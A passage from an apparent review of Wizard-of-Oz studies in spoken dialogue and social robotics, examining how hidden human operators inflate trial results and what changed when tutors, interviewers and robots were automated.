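An operator who corrects 7% of a system's replies may change a trial's result a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what would have happened without the corrections. Several experiments have measured the difference by running the same system with and without a person, or by taking away one of the operator's advantages. Most tested speech systems. The older ones used speech recognisers that made far more errors than current ones, so their percentages are out of date, but they still show how a person helps.

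### Hearing

An operator who listens to a participant directly mishears very little. Thomason and Litman (2013), in *Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System*, compared two otherwise identical versions of a spoken tutor that taught basic Newtonian physics to university students. In one, a hidden operator listened to each answer and marked it right or wrong. In the other, a speech recogniser with a word error rate of 19% transcribed each answer and a language-understanding program marked it.

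The program agreed with a human judge on 87% of answers. In 72% of its errors it rejected a correct answer, which could send the student through an unnecessary remedial explanation. A student who gave ten answers would have about one wrongly rejected (10 × 0.13 × 0.72).

Speech recognition errors limit very different systems in much the same way. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* reports a contest in which research teams built telephone systems for bus information, and the three most stable ones took calls from the public. The relation between word error rate and task completion was very similar in all three, although their designs had little in common. Accurate hearing may not be the operator's main contribution, however, because people do surprisingly well even when they cannot hear the participant at all.

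### Recovering from misunderstandings

In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003), Skantze had eight operators guide eight users around a simulated campus. The operators could not hear the users, but read the output of a speech recogniser that got about 42% of the words wrong and showed lower-confidence words in paler grey. They replied through a device that disguised their voices. The users knew they were dealing with a person, so this was not strictly a Wizard-of-Oz trial. Each pair attempted five routes, with ten minutes for each, and completed 80% of the 40 attempts overall.

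When a sentence came through as nonsense, the operators did one of three things, about equally often. They asked the user to repeat it, carried on giving directions, or asked a question about the user's surroundings. In one case, a user said she was passing the wooden house, and the recogniser produced "yes crossing address now". The operator asked whether she could see a restaurant sign. Such a question lets the operator check a guess about where the user is without recovering the lost words. After these questions, the operators failed to understand the next utterance significantly less often than usual. The other two responses brought no improvement.

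Users thought they had done worse the more often an operator admitted not understanding them, but the number of sentences the operators actually failed to understand had no detectable effect. Users said afterwards that the operators had almost always understood them, which was far from true. Satisfaction scores in a trial with a skilled operator therefore partly reflect how well the operator covers up failures.

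In *Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel* (2004), Williams and Young replaced the recogniser with a typist and a program that added realistic recognition errors to the typed text, so that they could control the error rate. Thirty-six users asked 12 operators for help with tasks such as finding a hotel in an invented town. The operators again saw only the text.

| Errors added | Word error rate per turn | Conversations | Completed within the time limit |
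|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24 | 83% |
| Low | 32% | 48 | 83% |
| Medium | 46% | 48 | 77% |
| High | 63% | 24 | 42% |

The operators completed as many tasks when nearly one word in three was wrong as they did with perfect text. Only two operators worked at each end of the range of error rates, so the individual percentages are rough, but it clearly took many errors to reduce the operators' performance.

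Here too, asking questions about the task helped at the medium error rate. Operators who asked one after a known problem were more likely to understand the next turn fully than those who tried to repair the misunderstanding directly. At the high error rate, asking questions led to more misunderstandings that the operators did not notice, plausibly because they could read a badly garbled answer as confirming whatever they already believed.

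Users rarely corrected the operators. After an unnoticed misunderstanding, at most about a fifth of users' turns contained an explicit sign of trouble. Users also rated the speech recognition more highly than the operators did, since only the operators could see the errors. Williams and Young point out that users could not check the information they received, so some may have left satisfied with a wrong answer. A skilled operator makes this more likely by keeping the conversation moving, and a trial that reports only satisfaction will miss it.

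Ordinary hidden-operator trials provide little evidence about how a machine would recover from its errors. In *A WOz Variant with Contrastive Conditions*, Levin and Passonneau note that dialogues from these trials rarely contain the misrecognitions typical of machines, and they propose restricting the operator step by step to make the dialogues more realistic.

### How small errors compound

A modest advantage on each turn can become a large one over a whole session. Suppose that a tutor must judge ten answers and that one wrong judgement spoils the lesson. If p is the chance of judging an answer correctly, and errors on different answers are independent, the chance of a flawless lesson of n answers is

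pⁿ

The program in Thomason and Litman's tutor handled each answer correctly with probability p = 0.87. If errors are independent, its chance of handling all ten answers in a lesson correctly is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%. For a careful operator with an assumed p of 0.98, the chance is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A difference of 11 percentage points per answer therefore becomes an overstatement of 57 points per lesson.

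The independence assumption is rarely true, because recognition errors tend to cluster on particular speakers. Suppose the program judges half of the students with 99% accuracy and the other half, whose accents it handles badly, with 75%. The average accuracy is still 87%, but the average chance of a flawless lesson rises to about 48%, with 90% for the first group and about 6% for the second. When errors cluster in this way, the simple formula underestimates the average chance of a flawless lesson.

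Errors can also cause further errors. Skantze describes "error spirals", in which users repeat or over-articulate a sentence that the system failed to understand. Spirals make flawed sessions worse because one error is more likely to lead to several, but they do not change the share of flawless sessions if the chance of a first error stays the same.

Repair works in the opposite direction. If the system notices and fixes a share r of its errors before they do any damage, the chance of a session without lasting errors becomes

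[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

With p = 0.87, fixing half of the errors raises the chance from 25% to 51%, and fixing four fifths raises it to 77%. An operator with p = 0.98 who fixes half of the remaining errors reaches 90%. Developers can therefore close part of the gap without improving the recogniser, and there is some evidence that they have. *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on Performance of DARPA Communicator* (Sanders and Le, 2004) compares trials of spoken travel-planning systems from 2000 and 2001. Word errors reduced task completion less in the later trials, and Sanders and Le believe this was because developers had found better ways to finish the task despite the errors.

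The formula also shows why it is hard to predict what will happen when the operator leaves, because the system loses the operator's accuracy and repairs at the same time.

### Choosing and timing the reply

A person may also choose better replies than software would from the same list. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014) with SimSensei, an animated interviewer that asks people about symptoms such as poor sleep. In one version, hidden operators decided when to start speaking or nod, and whether to ask a follow-up question or express sympathy. In the other, software built from records of operators' choices made these decisions. Both versions used the same library of questions and responses.

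Participants gave the operator-run version an average of 73.9 on a standard usability scale and the automatic version 67.2. The 6.7-point gap is a rare direct estimate of how much a hidden operator overstated a system. Gratch and colleagues think the gap arose because the automatic version made more errors. They excluded nine sessions in which the automatic system failed, so the true gap was probably larger. They report randomly assigning what participants were told about the interviewer, but do not report randomly assigning whether an operator actually ran it, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

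An operator's timing is hard to separate from their choice of replies, but one recent experiment comes close. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Torubarova, Miniota and Pereira (2026) had 25 people discuss ethical dilemmas with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Five hidden operators controlled it through three interfaces, and each participant had a five-minute conversation through each. Two of the interfaces showed the operator the same video and the same buttons for prepared replies, but one relied on a speech recogniser's transcript of what the participant said, while the other added live sound.

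Giving operators live sound cut the average wait for the robot's reply from 6.7 seconds to 2.7. It also raised participants' rating of the robot's intelligence from 3.2 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, though the available replies were the same. Some of that increase may have come from operators choosing better replies, because the transcripts contained mistakes. But three of the operators complained about timing as well as transcription errors when they worked without sound, and participants comparing the systems most often said that some were faster than others. Operators who can hear a sentence end know when to answer, and a prompt answer makes the robot seem more intelligent.

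### Situations that never arise

An operator can also prevent failures by keeping the machine out of situations it could not handle. The robot vacuum's operator did this deliberately by pressing "dock" instead of "stop".

An operator who marks answers accurately can also leave parts of a system untested without anyone intending it. In the physics tutor, students who used the automatic version reached three remedial questions that no student with the operator saw. Thomason and Litman left these questions out of their comparison because there was nothing to compare them with. Only six answers were involved, but if one of those remedial dialogues had contained a serious fault, the trial with the operator could not have revealed it.

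In open conversation, an operator can avoid trouble by giving replies that fit almost anything. Furhat's operators always had buttons for asking the participant to elaborate or for mentioning another viewpoint. An operator who has lost track of the conversation can press one of these and catch up while the participant talks. Software can do the same if it detects that it has lost track.

None of the experiments described here measured how much deliberate avoidance adds to a result. This is difficult to measure because a failure the operator prevented does not appear in the success rate, and a command log may record only an ordinary reply.

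### Participants speak differently to an operator

People also adjust their behaviour to how well a system understands them, which was the main subject of Thomason and Litman's study. Twenty-one students gave 1,542 answers to the version with the operator, and 25 other students gave 2,034 to the automatic version. Nobody told the students in the operator's group that a person was marking their answers.

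The automatic version sent students into remedial dialogues more often, so Thomason and Litman compared answers to the same question, for 111 questions. They measured ten features of each answer's sound, including its duration, pitch and loudness, and 69 features of its wording, such as the share of pronouns. At least one feature differed significantly between the groups on 61 questions, which made up about 67% of the turns. To allow for ordinary differences between students, this count excludes any feature that also differed when they divided the students into two groups at random. When they repeated the random division ten times and excluded every feature that differed in any of the ten, the remaining questions still made up 58% of the turns.

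Students used fewer words with the automatic version but took longer to say them. When asked how the directions of two forces compared, nine students with the operator answered "they are opposite" and three answered "opposite". With the automatic version, two gave the full sentence and eight gave the single word. Slow, loud and over-articulated speech was also more common with the automatic version, and one student took almost four seconds to say "yes".

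The 67% figure is the share of turns that belonged to questions on which at least one feature differed, and most answers to those questions may have been much alike. With 79 features tested on every question, chance alone would also produce some significant differences. The direction of the differences is more convincing, because chance differences should go each way about equally often. Duration differed on 19 questions, and answers to the automatic version were longer on 18 of them. Pronoun use differed on ten questions, and students with the operator version used more pronouns on all ten. However, the two groups came from separate experiments and were not randomly assigned to the versions, which weakens the comparison.

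Thomason and Litman suggest that students lose confidence in a tutor that misjudges them and start to speak more defensively. They expected the difference to grow during a session but did not test this. The speech features also do not measure how much the students learned, which other experiments with the tutor examined.

The change in speech matters when developers train software on recordings of an operator-run trial. Thomason and Litman cite a 2011 study by Drummond and Litman, in which a small training set from an automatic tutor gave better results than a large one from a similar tutor with an operator. The larger set presumably contained the relaxed, full sentences of people who had been understood, which the finished system would receive less often.

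A larger comparison, in Japanese, also found differences, but not all in the same direction. In *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors*, Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2024) studied recordings of people talking to ERICA, a humanlike android that either ran automatically or had a hidden operator. In 209 sessions ERICA listened sympathetically while people talked about subjects such as food or travel, and in 73 it gave them a practice job interview. Elmers and colleagues split the participants' speech at every pause of at least a fifth of a second and compared the resulting segments.

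| Participants' speech | Listening, operator | Listening, automatic | Interview, operator | Interview, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| Characters per second | 6.6 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Stretches with a listener's signal such as "mhmm" | 11.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% | 9.5% |
| Stretches with a filler such as "um" | 30.0% | 26.9% | 30.1% | 46.1% |
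| Stretches with laughter | 4.0% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

In both the listening sessions and the interviews, people spoke faster, laughed more and gave more signals of attention when an operator controlled the robot. But the operator's presence led them to speak in longer stretches in the listening sessions and shorter ones in the interviews, so researchers cannot correct for the operator by applying the same adjustment to every trial.

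The operator's understanding is only one possible cause of these differences. ERICA's operators spoke through the robot in their own voices, while the automatic version used a synthetic voice, and people may laugh more readily with a human voice. The researchers also collected the recordings over several years. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, but the results look more certain than they are. The tests treated each stretch of speech as a separate observation, even though an average listening session supplied about 200 stretches from the same person.

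Elmers and colleagues also trained programs to tell from a few seconds of speech whether an operator had been present. The best program was right 71% of the time for the listening sessions, where always guessing "operator" would have scored 64%. For the interviews, the figures were 69% and 51%. The operator's influence was therefore detectable, but even the best programs were often wrong.

### The real operator and the believed one

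Who runs a system and who the participant thinks runs it affect the result separately, and an ordinary hidden-operator trial cannot distinguish the two effects. Gratch and colleagues varied both. They told some participants that the interviewer was a computer program and others that it was a puppet controlled by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. Within each group, an operator ran the interviewer for some participants, and it ran automatically for the others.

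| Average score | Told computer | Told human | Operator ran it | Software ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a negative judgement | 16.5 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Managing the impression they made | 56.3 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| Usability | 72.5 | 68.5 | 73.9 | 67.2 |

People who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of a negative judgement and less concerned with making a good impression. Whether a human or a computer actually ran the interviewer had no detectable effect on either. The actual operator did affect usability, while belief had a smaller effect that fell just short of significance. USC Today, the news site of the researchers' university, reported on a journal article led by Lucas that also found people more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing them.

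If belief drives willingness to disclose, a hidden-operator trial can be fairly good evidence about that willingness, as long as participants think the system is automatic. The same trial would be poor evidence about usability. However, the experiment by Gratch and colleagues was limited because they asked people how they felt and did not measure what they disclosed. They also kept only 154 of the 239 participants they recruited. They excluded sessions in which the operator had learned what the participant believed, and participants who answered incorrectly when asked who controlled the interviewer. Dropping people for their beliefs can leave groups that differ in other ways, such as how trusting they are.

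The effect of belief may also fade. Skantze describes a 1993 experiment by Amalberti, Carbonell and Falzon, in which people asked an operator with a distorted voice for air travel information. The researchers told one group that the voice was a computer and the other that it was a person on a noisy line. The groups spoke differently at first, but many of the differences disappeared over repeated trials, though those who believed they had a human partner continued to cooperate more to solve problems. If this holds generally, people's beliefs about the system matter most in a short first meeting, and its performance matters more as they get to know it.

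Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, tested what happens when a robot reveals its operator at the start. Twenty-nine adults played Connect 4 against a computer, with a robot suggesting their moves. A hidden operator always controlled the robot. The robot told 11 participants that a human was controlling it, told nine that it was fully autonomous, and didn't tell the other nine either way.

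The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the robot's likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, but some of their behaviour did differ. In the second round, when the robot gave deliberately poor advice, participants followed the advice less if the robot had claimed to be autonomous than if it had said nothing. After the games, the robot asked participants to prove that they were human, and they made more effort if it had claimed to be autonomous than if it had admitted to having an operator.

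Nasir and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need to hide the operator, but their results support this only weakly because many participants did not believe what the robot told them about who was in control. Of the 11 told that a human was in control, three believed it afterwards, three thought the robot was autonomous and five were unsure. Of the nine told that the robot was autonomous, four believed it. Since only seven of the 20 participants believed what they were told, the two groups' similar ratings mainly show that the announcement was unconvincing. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

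Revealing the operator afterwards can change people's opinions of the robot. Nasir and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Tozadore and colleagues in which children rated a remotely controlled robot, learned that a person had been operating it, and rated it again. The children rated its intelligence lower the second time. They had been crediting the robot with the operator's abilities, and at least some of them stopped doing so once they knew.

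### Where an operator does worse than a machine

People in conversation typically reply to each other after about a fifth of a second. With the fastest of the three operator interfaces that Torubarova and colleagues tested, the average wait was 2.3 seconds. When the operators had only the transcript, the wait was 6.7 seconds and the robot interrupted the participant at about 18% of speaker changes. Two operators said they felt rude when this happened. An automatic system that could reply within a second would be faster than any of these operators.

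Menus cause part of the delay. Furhat's two button interfaces offered ten permanent buttons and up to four more that changed with the conversation. The operators could also type a reply, but the researchers warned them to avoid long pauses. One operator found both button interfaces too inflexible to react to subtle changes in the participant's behavior. Skantze considered having operators type replies for a synthetic voice to read out, but in pilot tests this was too slow, and operators tended to type less than they wanted to say. In such a trial, the machine would seem terse because of the operator's typing speed.

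The third interface removed the menu. The operators wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke freely in their own voices, while the robot's face copied their gaze and facial expressions. Participants rated this version highest overall, at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for buttons with live sound and 2.8 for buttons with a transcript. With the same five operators, the robot's score varied by a full point depending on their equipment. A low score in a hidden-operator trial may be due to a bad control panel, and software that beats an operator using one has not necessarily matched a person's abilities.

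The headset also had drawbacks. About 42% of participants suspected that a human was controlling that version, and more than half of them mentioned the voice. The operators found the headset the most demanding of the three interfaces, and two had trouble remembering the arguments they were supposed to make. One described feeling overwhelmed by the effort of concentrating.

Such effort makes fatigue likely, though Torubarova and colleagues measured workload, not whether performance declined over the day. Each of their operators ran 15 conversations of only five minutes. Many trials demand much more of the operator, and Skantze notes that a hidden operator must be both very fast and very accurate to keep up the deception. Small declines would matter because errors compound. If an operator's accuracy slipped from 98% per turn in the morning to 95% by late afternoon, the chance of ten correct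 turns in a row would fall from 82% to 60%, and later participants would be using a noticeably worse system.

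## What happened when the operator was removed

The most direct way to find out what an operator contributed is to automate the operator's job and repeat the trial. The developers of ITSPOKE, the spoken physics tutor used in Thomason and Litman's comparison of students' speech, did this twice. Their experiments are the clearest record of what happens to a learning result when software replaces the operator.

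### A physics tutor that lost its operator twice

The developers wanted ITSPOKE to respond to how sure a student sounded as well as whether the answer was right. A student who hesitantly answers "gravity" may be correct without knowing why, so the adaptive version confirmed the answer and then added the explanation that the ordinary version gave only after wrong answers.

In the early trials, the hidden operator marked each answer as right or wrong and as certain or uncertain, and software chose the response from those labels. Forbes-Riley and Litman describe the first trial, held in 2006–07, in *Student Uncertainty*. Sixty students worked on a single problem for 20 to 25 minutes. All groups learned, but the version that adapted to uncertainty did no better than one that ignored it or one that added explanations after a random 15% of correct answers. They concluded that the session had been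 too short.

The 2007 trial was longer, with 81 students and five problems. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011), in *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system*, tested two ways of responding to uncertainty, and only the simpler one improved learning. It gave the same extra explanation to every student who was wrong or unsure, while the complex one changed the presentation according to the combination of correctness and certainty.

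In 2008, software replaced the operator. It had to mark students' answers and judge whether the students were uncertain. Its uncertainty detector considered each answer's sound, wording and place in the dialogue. Seventy-two students used this automatic tutor. *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) reports that the adaptive version did better than its two non-adaptive controls, but that the difference was significant only for a subset of the students. A 2012 paper by the same researchers describes the trial as having shown an improvement, without mentioning that the difference was significant only for a subset.

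That later paper, *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue*, is useful for judging the size of the effects. It measures learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who rises from 50% to 75% has made half of the possible improvement, which counts as a gain of 50%. In the 2007 trial, the 21 students with the non-adaptive tutor had an average gain of 38%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Students with the simple adaptive version did better (p = .001). If that p-value came from an ordinary comparison of two averages, with about 20 students in each group, it corresponds to a difference of roughly 1.1 standard deviations, or 22 points, which is very large for a change to a tutor's responses.

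The second step from operator to software involved a tutor that also adapted to disengagement, meaning answers given with little effort or interest. When an operator detected both uncertainty and disengagement, 19 students had an average gain of 58%. Another 19, whose tutor responded only to uncertainty, had an average gain of 65%, which was not significantly different. Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014), in *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System*, then automated the detection and ran a new trial with 67 students, using the same tests.

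| Average learning gain | With an operator | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor responded to uncertainty and disengagement | 58% (19 students) | 53% (23 students) |
| Tutor responded to neither | 38% (21 students) | 47% (22 students) |
| Difference | 20 points | 7 points |

The benefit of adapting shrank from about one standard deviation with a hidden operator to about 0.3 in the automatic trial, where it was not significant. A third automatic group, whose tutor responded only to disengagement, had a gain of 51%.

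The table compares groups from three experiments, because the operator's non-adaptive group dates from 2007. Forbes-Riley and Litman call conclusions from such comparisons tenuous. They had also removed two students whose scores fell, one from each of the two 2012 groups. The 13-point shrinkage has a standard error of about nine points, estimated from the spread of the scores, so chance could account for it.

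If the shrinkage is real, about two thirds of it came from the non-adaptive tutor doing better without its operator. This may be because students whose correct answers the software rejects get the explanation meant for wrong answers. The adaptive tutor gives the same explanation to students who are right but unsure, so the software's mistakes could have given the control group part of the treatment. Nobody has tested this possibility, but it is a reason to compare each arm of a trial before and after automation, as well as the difference between the arms.

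In the automatic trial, men gained 59% with both adaptations, 62% with the response to disengagement alone, and 39% with neither. Women gained 48%, 41% and 55%, and those differences were not significant. Litman and Forbes-Riley had earlier found that, with an operator, responding to uncertainty helped only women. Each subgroup in the automatic trial had between seven and 16 students, so a pattern like this could easily be due to chance. Even so, the benefit was partial with the operator too, so removing the operator did not simply turn a general benefit into a partial one.

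### Fewer adaptations than planned

Forbes-Riley and Litman blamed the weak result of 2008 mainly on the uncertainty detector. It was inaccurate, so students received fewer adaptations than the design intended. Suppose that responding to every uncertain answer would raise the average gain by e points, and that the detector catches a share s of those answers. If the benefit grows in proportion to the number of responses, and false alarms do neither good nor harm, then

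effect with software = s × e

For example, a detector that catches 40% of uncertain answers would turn a 20-point effect into an 8-point one. The number of students needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size, so the trial would need about six times as many students (1/0.4²). The 2008 trial had about 24 students per version, hardly more than in 2007. Even if the adaptation worked perfectly whenever the software triggered it, a trial of that size would often miss the benefit.

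Some evidence suggested that the adaptation itself still worked. When the software correctly recognised uncertainty and responded to it, students' performance at that point in the dialogue improved significantly. Students who received a larger share of the intended adaptations also performed better overall. The second finding is only a correlation. Students who speak clearly may be both easier for the software to classify and better at physics.

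The operator did not detect uncertainty perfectly either. The person who labelled uncertainty in these studies and another trained annotator had an agreement of 0.62 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether answers were correct was 0.85. Judging uncertainty requires interpretation even for people, so the operator-run trial does not show what perfect detection would achieve.

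Another example is a tutor for damage control on ships. In a 2006 experiment by Pon-Barry and colleagues, described by Forbes-Riley and Litman, the software looked for uncertainty in the form of hedges such as "I think", filled pauses such as "um", and slow replies. Learning improved significantly when the tutor gave the same kinds of response after every answer, but not when it responded only after finding one of these signs. Developers who cannot automate an operator's judgement may therefore do better to give everyone the help, as long as the extra help doesn't burden users much.

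Several things besides the operator changed in ITSPOKE between 2007 and 2008. The developers dropped the complex strategy, added a sixth problem, slightly altered when the extra explanations appeared, and recruited new students. But in 2008 they also randomly assigned students to either the automatic tutor or an operator-run one with the simple strategy, so the effect of automation could be separated from these changes. Comparing how much these two groups learned would give much better evidence than a comparison with 2007, although only 19 students had the operator, which is enough to reveal only a large difference.

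### Software trained on an operator's sessions

The 2008 detector was trained on the 2007 sessions, in which a person understood nearly everything the students said. Drummond and Litman (2011), in *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models*, tested whether such sessions are good training data. They trained several detectors on different sets of answers and tested them all on 5,305 answers from 53 users of the automatic tutor.

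Each detector's score was its F1, which combines precision (the share of its labels that were right) with recall (the share of true cases it found). Certain and uncertain answers had equal weight, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Training answers | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-run, 2007 | 6,561 | 53.8% |
| Operator-run, 2008 | 1,812 | 56.7% |
| Automatic, 2008 | 1,911 | 58.8% |
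| Both operator-run sets | 8,373 | 63.5% |
| Operator-run 2007 and automatic 2008 | 8,472 | 65.8% |
| Operator-run 2008 and automatic 2008 | 3,723 | 68.4% |
| All three | 10,284 | 65.9% |

The automatic set beat the 2007 set by five points, although it was less than a third of the size. Only part of this advantage can be due to the operator, because the two sets in which an operator did the listening also differ by almost three points. That difference must come from something else, such as the changed lessons or the new students. The fairest comparison is between the two 2008 sets, which were nearly the same in size and content, and there the automatic set was ahead by about two points. Drummond and Litman did not test any of these differences for statistical significance.

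The researchers had tried to make the data sets comparable by running the operator's recordings through the speech recogniser afterwards, so that every detector was trained on machine transcripts. This could not reproduce the effect of recognition errors on the conversation. When the automatic tutor misheard an answer, it gave a puzzling response, and the student's next answer was a reaction to it. Conversations with the operator had continued without this disruption.

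The best detector was trained on the 2008 operator-run and automatic answers together, so operator-run sessions are still useful for training. Drummond and Litman suggest adding a small amount of data from a first automatic version before building the final one. Developers who train only on operator-run sessions risk automating the system with a detector that was not trained on the consequences of its own mistakes.

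### An interviewer with fewer things to say

The animated health interviewer SimSensei went through the same stages. Its developers studied interviews between people, then had operators run the character, and then wrote software that imitated the operators. Gratch and colleagues compared the operator-run and automated versions and found the operator-run version better on usability by about half a standard deviation.

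Removing the operator changed what the interviewer could say as well as who chose it. *A Demonstration of Dialogue Processing in SimSensei Kiosk* (Morbini, DeVault and colleagues, 2014) describes an automatic interviewer with about 100 fixed utterances, 60 of them main questions in a mostly fixed order. Recorded interviews run by operators contain 191 different prompts, nearly twice as many.

The software could also interpret little of what people said. One program sorted each utterance into types such as a statement or a yes-no answer, and another classified it as positive or negative from its words. Two more recognised a few expected replies, such as the name of a city or a remark about being close to one's family. Simple rules then determined whether the character would express sympathy, ask for more detail or go on to the next question. The software waited to respond until a pause exceeded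 a threshold, which the developers had set using the earlier interviews. If the character interrupted someone, it apologised and waited longer from then on.

This design suited the task because an interviewer can ask about someone's sleep, say "tell me more about that," and keep the conversation going without following the story. Without the operator's understanding, the developers designed a conversation that required less of it, and the usability score suggests that users noticed only part of the loss.

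However, the score leaves out the nine of 97 automatic sessions in which the system failed. If those nine people had each given the system 40 points, for example, the automatic average would have dropped from 67.2 to about 64.6 and the gap grown from 6.7 points to about nine. A 9% failure rate would also matter more to a clinic than a modest difference in average ratings.

The operators also influenced the project's public collection of their interviews. It covers 189 people, and many researchers have used it to build programs that detect depression. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) explains that the limited set of prompts was supposed to reduce differences caused by the interviewer. But the operators still chose which prompts to use, and Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) showed in *DAIC-WOZ* how much those choices reveal.

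The researchers trained programs on 107 of the interviews and tested them on 35 others, 12 of them with people in the depressed group. One type of program had an F1 score of 0.72 when given only the participants' words and 0.84 when given only the interviewer's. A second type scored 0.85 and 0.88. Both types therefore identified depressed people at least as well from the interviewer's words alone as from the participants' words.

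The explanation lay mostly in the second half of the interviews, where the character asked about past mental health problems. If someone said they had been diagnosed with depression, the operator asked follow-up questions, such as how long ago it was and whether they still went to therapy. The programs learned to detect those questions. When the first type of program was trained on only the first half of the interviewer's prompts, its score fell to 0.60.

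A program that relies on this shortcut bases its diagnosis partly on the operator's reaction, so it could fail if the automatic interviewer asks different follow-up questions. Burdisso and colleagues did not test it on automatic interviews, and the shortcut might still partly work there, because software can also ask a fixed follow-up question after a "yes". Still, for detectors built on such recordings, removing the operator may weaken the diagnosis as well as the conversation, even if the diagnostic software stays the same.

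SimSensei's successor later produced useful results without an operator. *Clinical interviewing by a virtual human agent with automatic behavior analysis* (Rizzo, Lucas and colleagues, 2016) describes its interviews with military personnel before and after a deployment to Afghanistan. The service members reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to the virtual interviewer than on the military's official health questionnaire. Because the comparison was with a form, which they may have seen as riskier for their careers, it does not measure the effect of removing the operator. But it is the more relevant comparison for a clinic choosing between the form and the interviewer.

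### Removing most of the help

Automation can happen in stages. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of an animated listener that encourages people to talk about topics such as a recent holiday. Twenty university students talked to each version for eight minutes. In one version, a person did all the talking through the character. In another, software produced short reactions and questions based on words it had recognised. The third used the same software, but a person could take over briefly when the software detected trouble, such as a long silence or a series of bland replies.

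Students rated the fully human-run listener highest on all five measures. The version with takeovers had higher averages than the automatic one on all five, but the difference was significant only for empathy and interest in the conversation, not for naturalness, satisfaction or timing.

The takeovers were also short. The operator spoke for an average of 18.5 seconds per eight-minute session, or about 4% of the time, and four of the 20 students had no takeovers. Kawai and colleagues noticed that the help mainly raised the lowest ratings, while the students who liked the listener most rated both versions about equally. If that pattern holds, removing the operator would mostly hurt people who already found the system hard to talk to, and the change in the average rating would understate how much worse it became for them.

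Students with more takeovers enjoyed the session slightly less, though the relation was weak. The software asked for help when a conversation was going badly, so the worst conversations got the most help, and the lower ratings do not show that the takeovers did harm. Intervention logs from any human-assisted trial have the same problem, so comparing users who needed a lot of help with users who needed little cannot show what the help achieved.

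In pilot sessions, the operators could step in whenever they liked. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and the supervised version did no better than the automatic one. A human-assisted trial can therefore overstate the system's performance only slightly if the operator is passive.

The students in the two versions with an operator knew in advance that a person was involved, and the operator's voice sounded different from the character's. Some of the higher empathy ratings may reflect students knowing that a human was listening. The full-time operator could also say anything, whereas the software had only a few types of reply, so the gap between them reflects both the operator's better judgement and the operator's greater freedom in what to say.

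### Changing the task to suit the machine

The robots in the European L2TOR project taught young children words in a second language. *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots* (2019) reports the project's largest trial, in which 194 Dutch children aged five and six were taught 34 English words over seven lessons. The designers aimed for a fully automatic tutor, but speech recognition for young children was too unreliable, so they moved most of the interaction to a tablet. To teach the word "one", for example, the robot asked the child to put one monkey into a cage on the screen, which the software could check without speech recognition.

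An operator still had one job, which was to indicate whether the child had spoken after the robot asked them to repeat a word, because software could not reliably detect even that. *Second Language Tutoring using Social Robots* explains that the robot praised any attempt, right or wrong. If the child stayed silent, the robot asked again up to twice and then suggested saying the word together. The lesson then continued whether or not the child spoke. The operator could therefore affect the encouragement a child received, but could not correct pronunciation or choose what to teach. Any overstatement in the children's test scores is likely to be small because the operator's role was so limited.

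The trial had four groups. Three were taught English words, one by a robot that made gestures illustrating the words, one by a robot without those gestures, and one by the tablet alone. The fourth, a control group, danced with the robot and had no English lessons. Children learned and remembered words about as well with the robot as with the tablet alone, and the gestures made no difference. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they are less likely to have searched the data for a favourable result.

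The trial had no operator-run version for comparison, so it cannot show whether removing the operator eliminated the robot's advantage. It does show a drawback of simplifying a lesson to automate it. Once the lesson runs through a tablet, the tablet can deliver most of it without the robot. A robot that could hear children and correct their speech might have done better, but the trial did not include one.

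The DREAM project, also European, built a therapy robot for autistic children and chose to keep a supervisor. Under this arrangement, known as supervised autonomy, software tracked the child's behaviour and proposed the robot's next action, and a therapist could overrule it. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing et al., 2020) describes the main evaluation, which recorded 61 children in more than 3,000 sessions. Half the children worked with a Nao robot under a therapist's supervision and half worked directly with a therapist, all following the same behavioural protocol. The comparison can test whether a supervised robot is a reasonable alternative to ordinary therapy, but not what the supervisor contributed, because no group had the robot without one.

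Facebook's commercial assistant M relied on human supervisors who proved too expensive to keep and too hard to replace with software. Facebook launched it in 2015 for a limited group of users in California, who could ask it to book restaurants, buy presents or deal with a company on their behalf. The company disclosed that people trained and supervised the software, and they completed the tasks it could not. In January 2018, when Facebook was closing the service, *Wired* reported one insider's estimate that automation had never passed 30%. The estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and it is unclear whether it refers to whole requests or to steps within them.

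M Suggestions survived, keeping the name but doing a different job: it automatically proposed small actions during a chat, such as sharing a location or sending money. Users who can ask for anything and usually get it have no reason to keep their requests simple, so the human staff who made M impressive also attracted the requests that were hardest to automate. The popularity of such a service is evidence that people want a capable assistant, but not that they want the limited feature that replaces it.

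### Where software kept up

Removing the operator does not always make the system worse. Engwall, Lopes and Cumbal (2022), in *Is a Wizard-of-Oz Required for Robot-Led Conversation Practice...*, studied a robot that led conversations with pairs of adults practising a new language. Most earlier studies of this kind used a hidden operator, because learners' speech is hard to recognise and social conversation is hard to plan.

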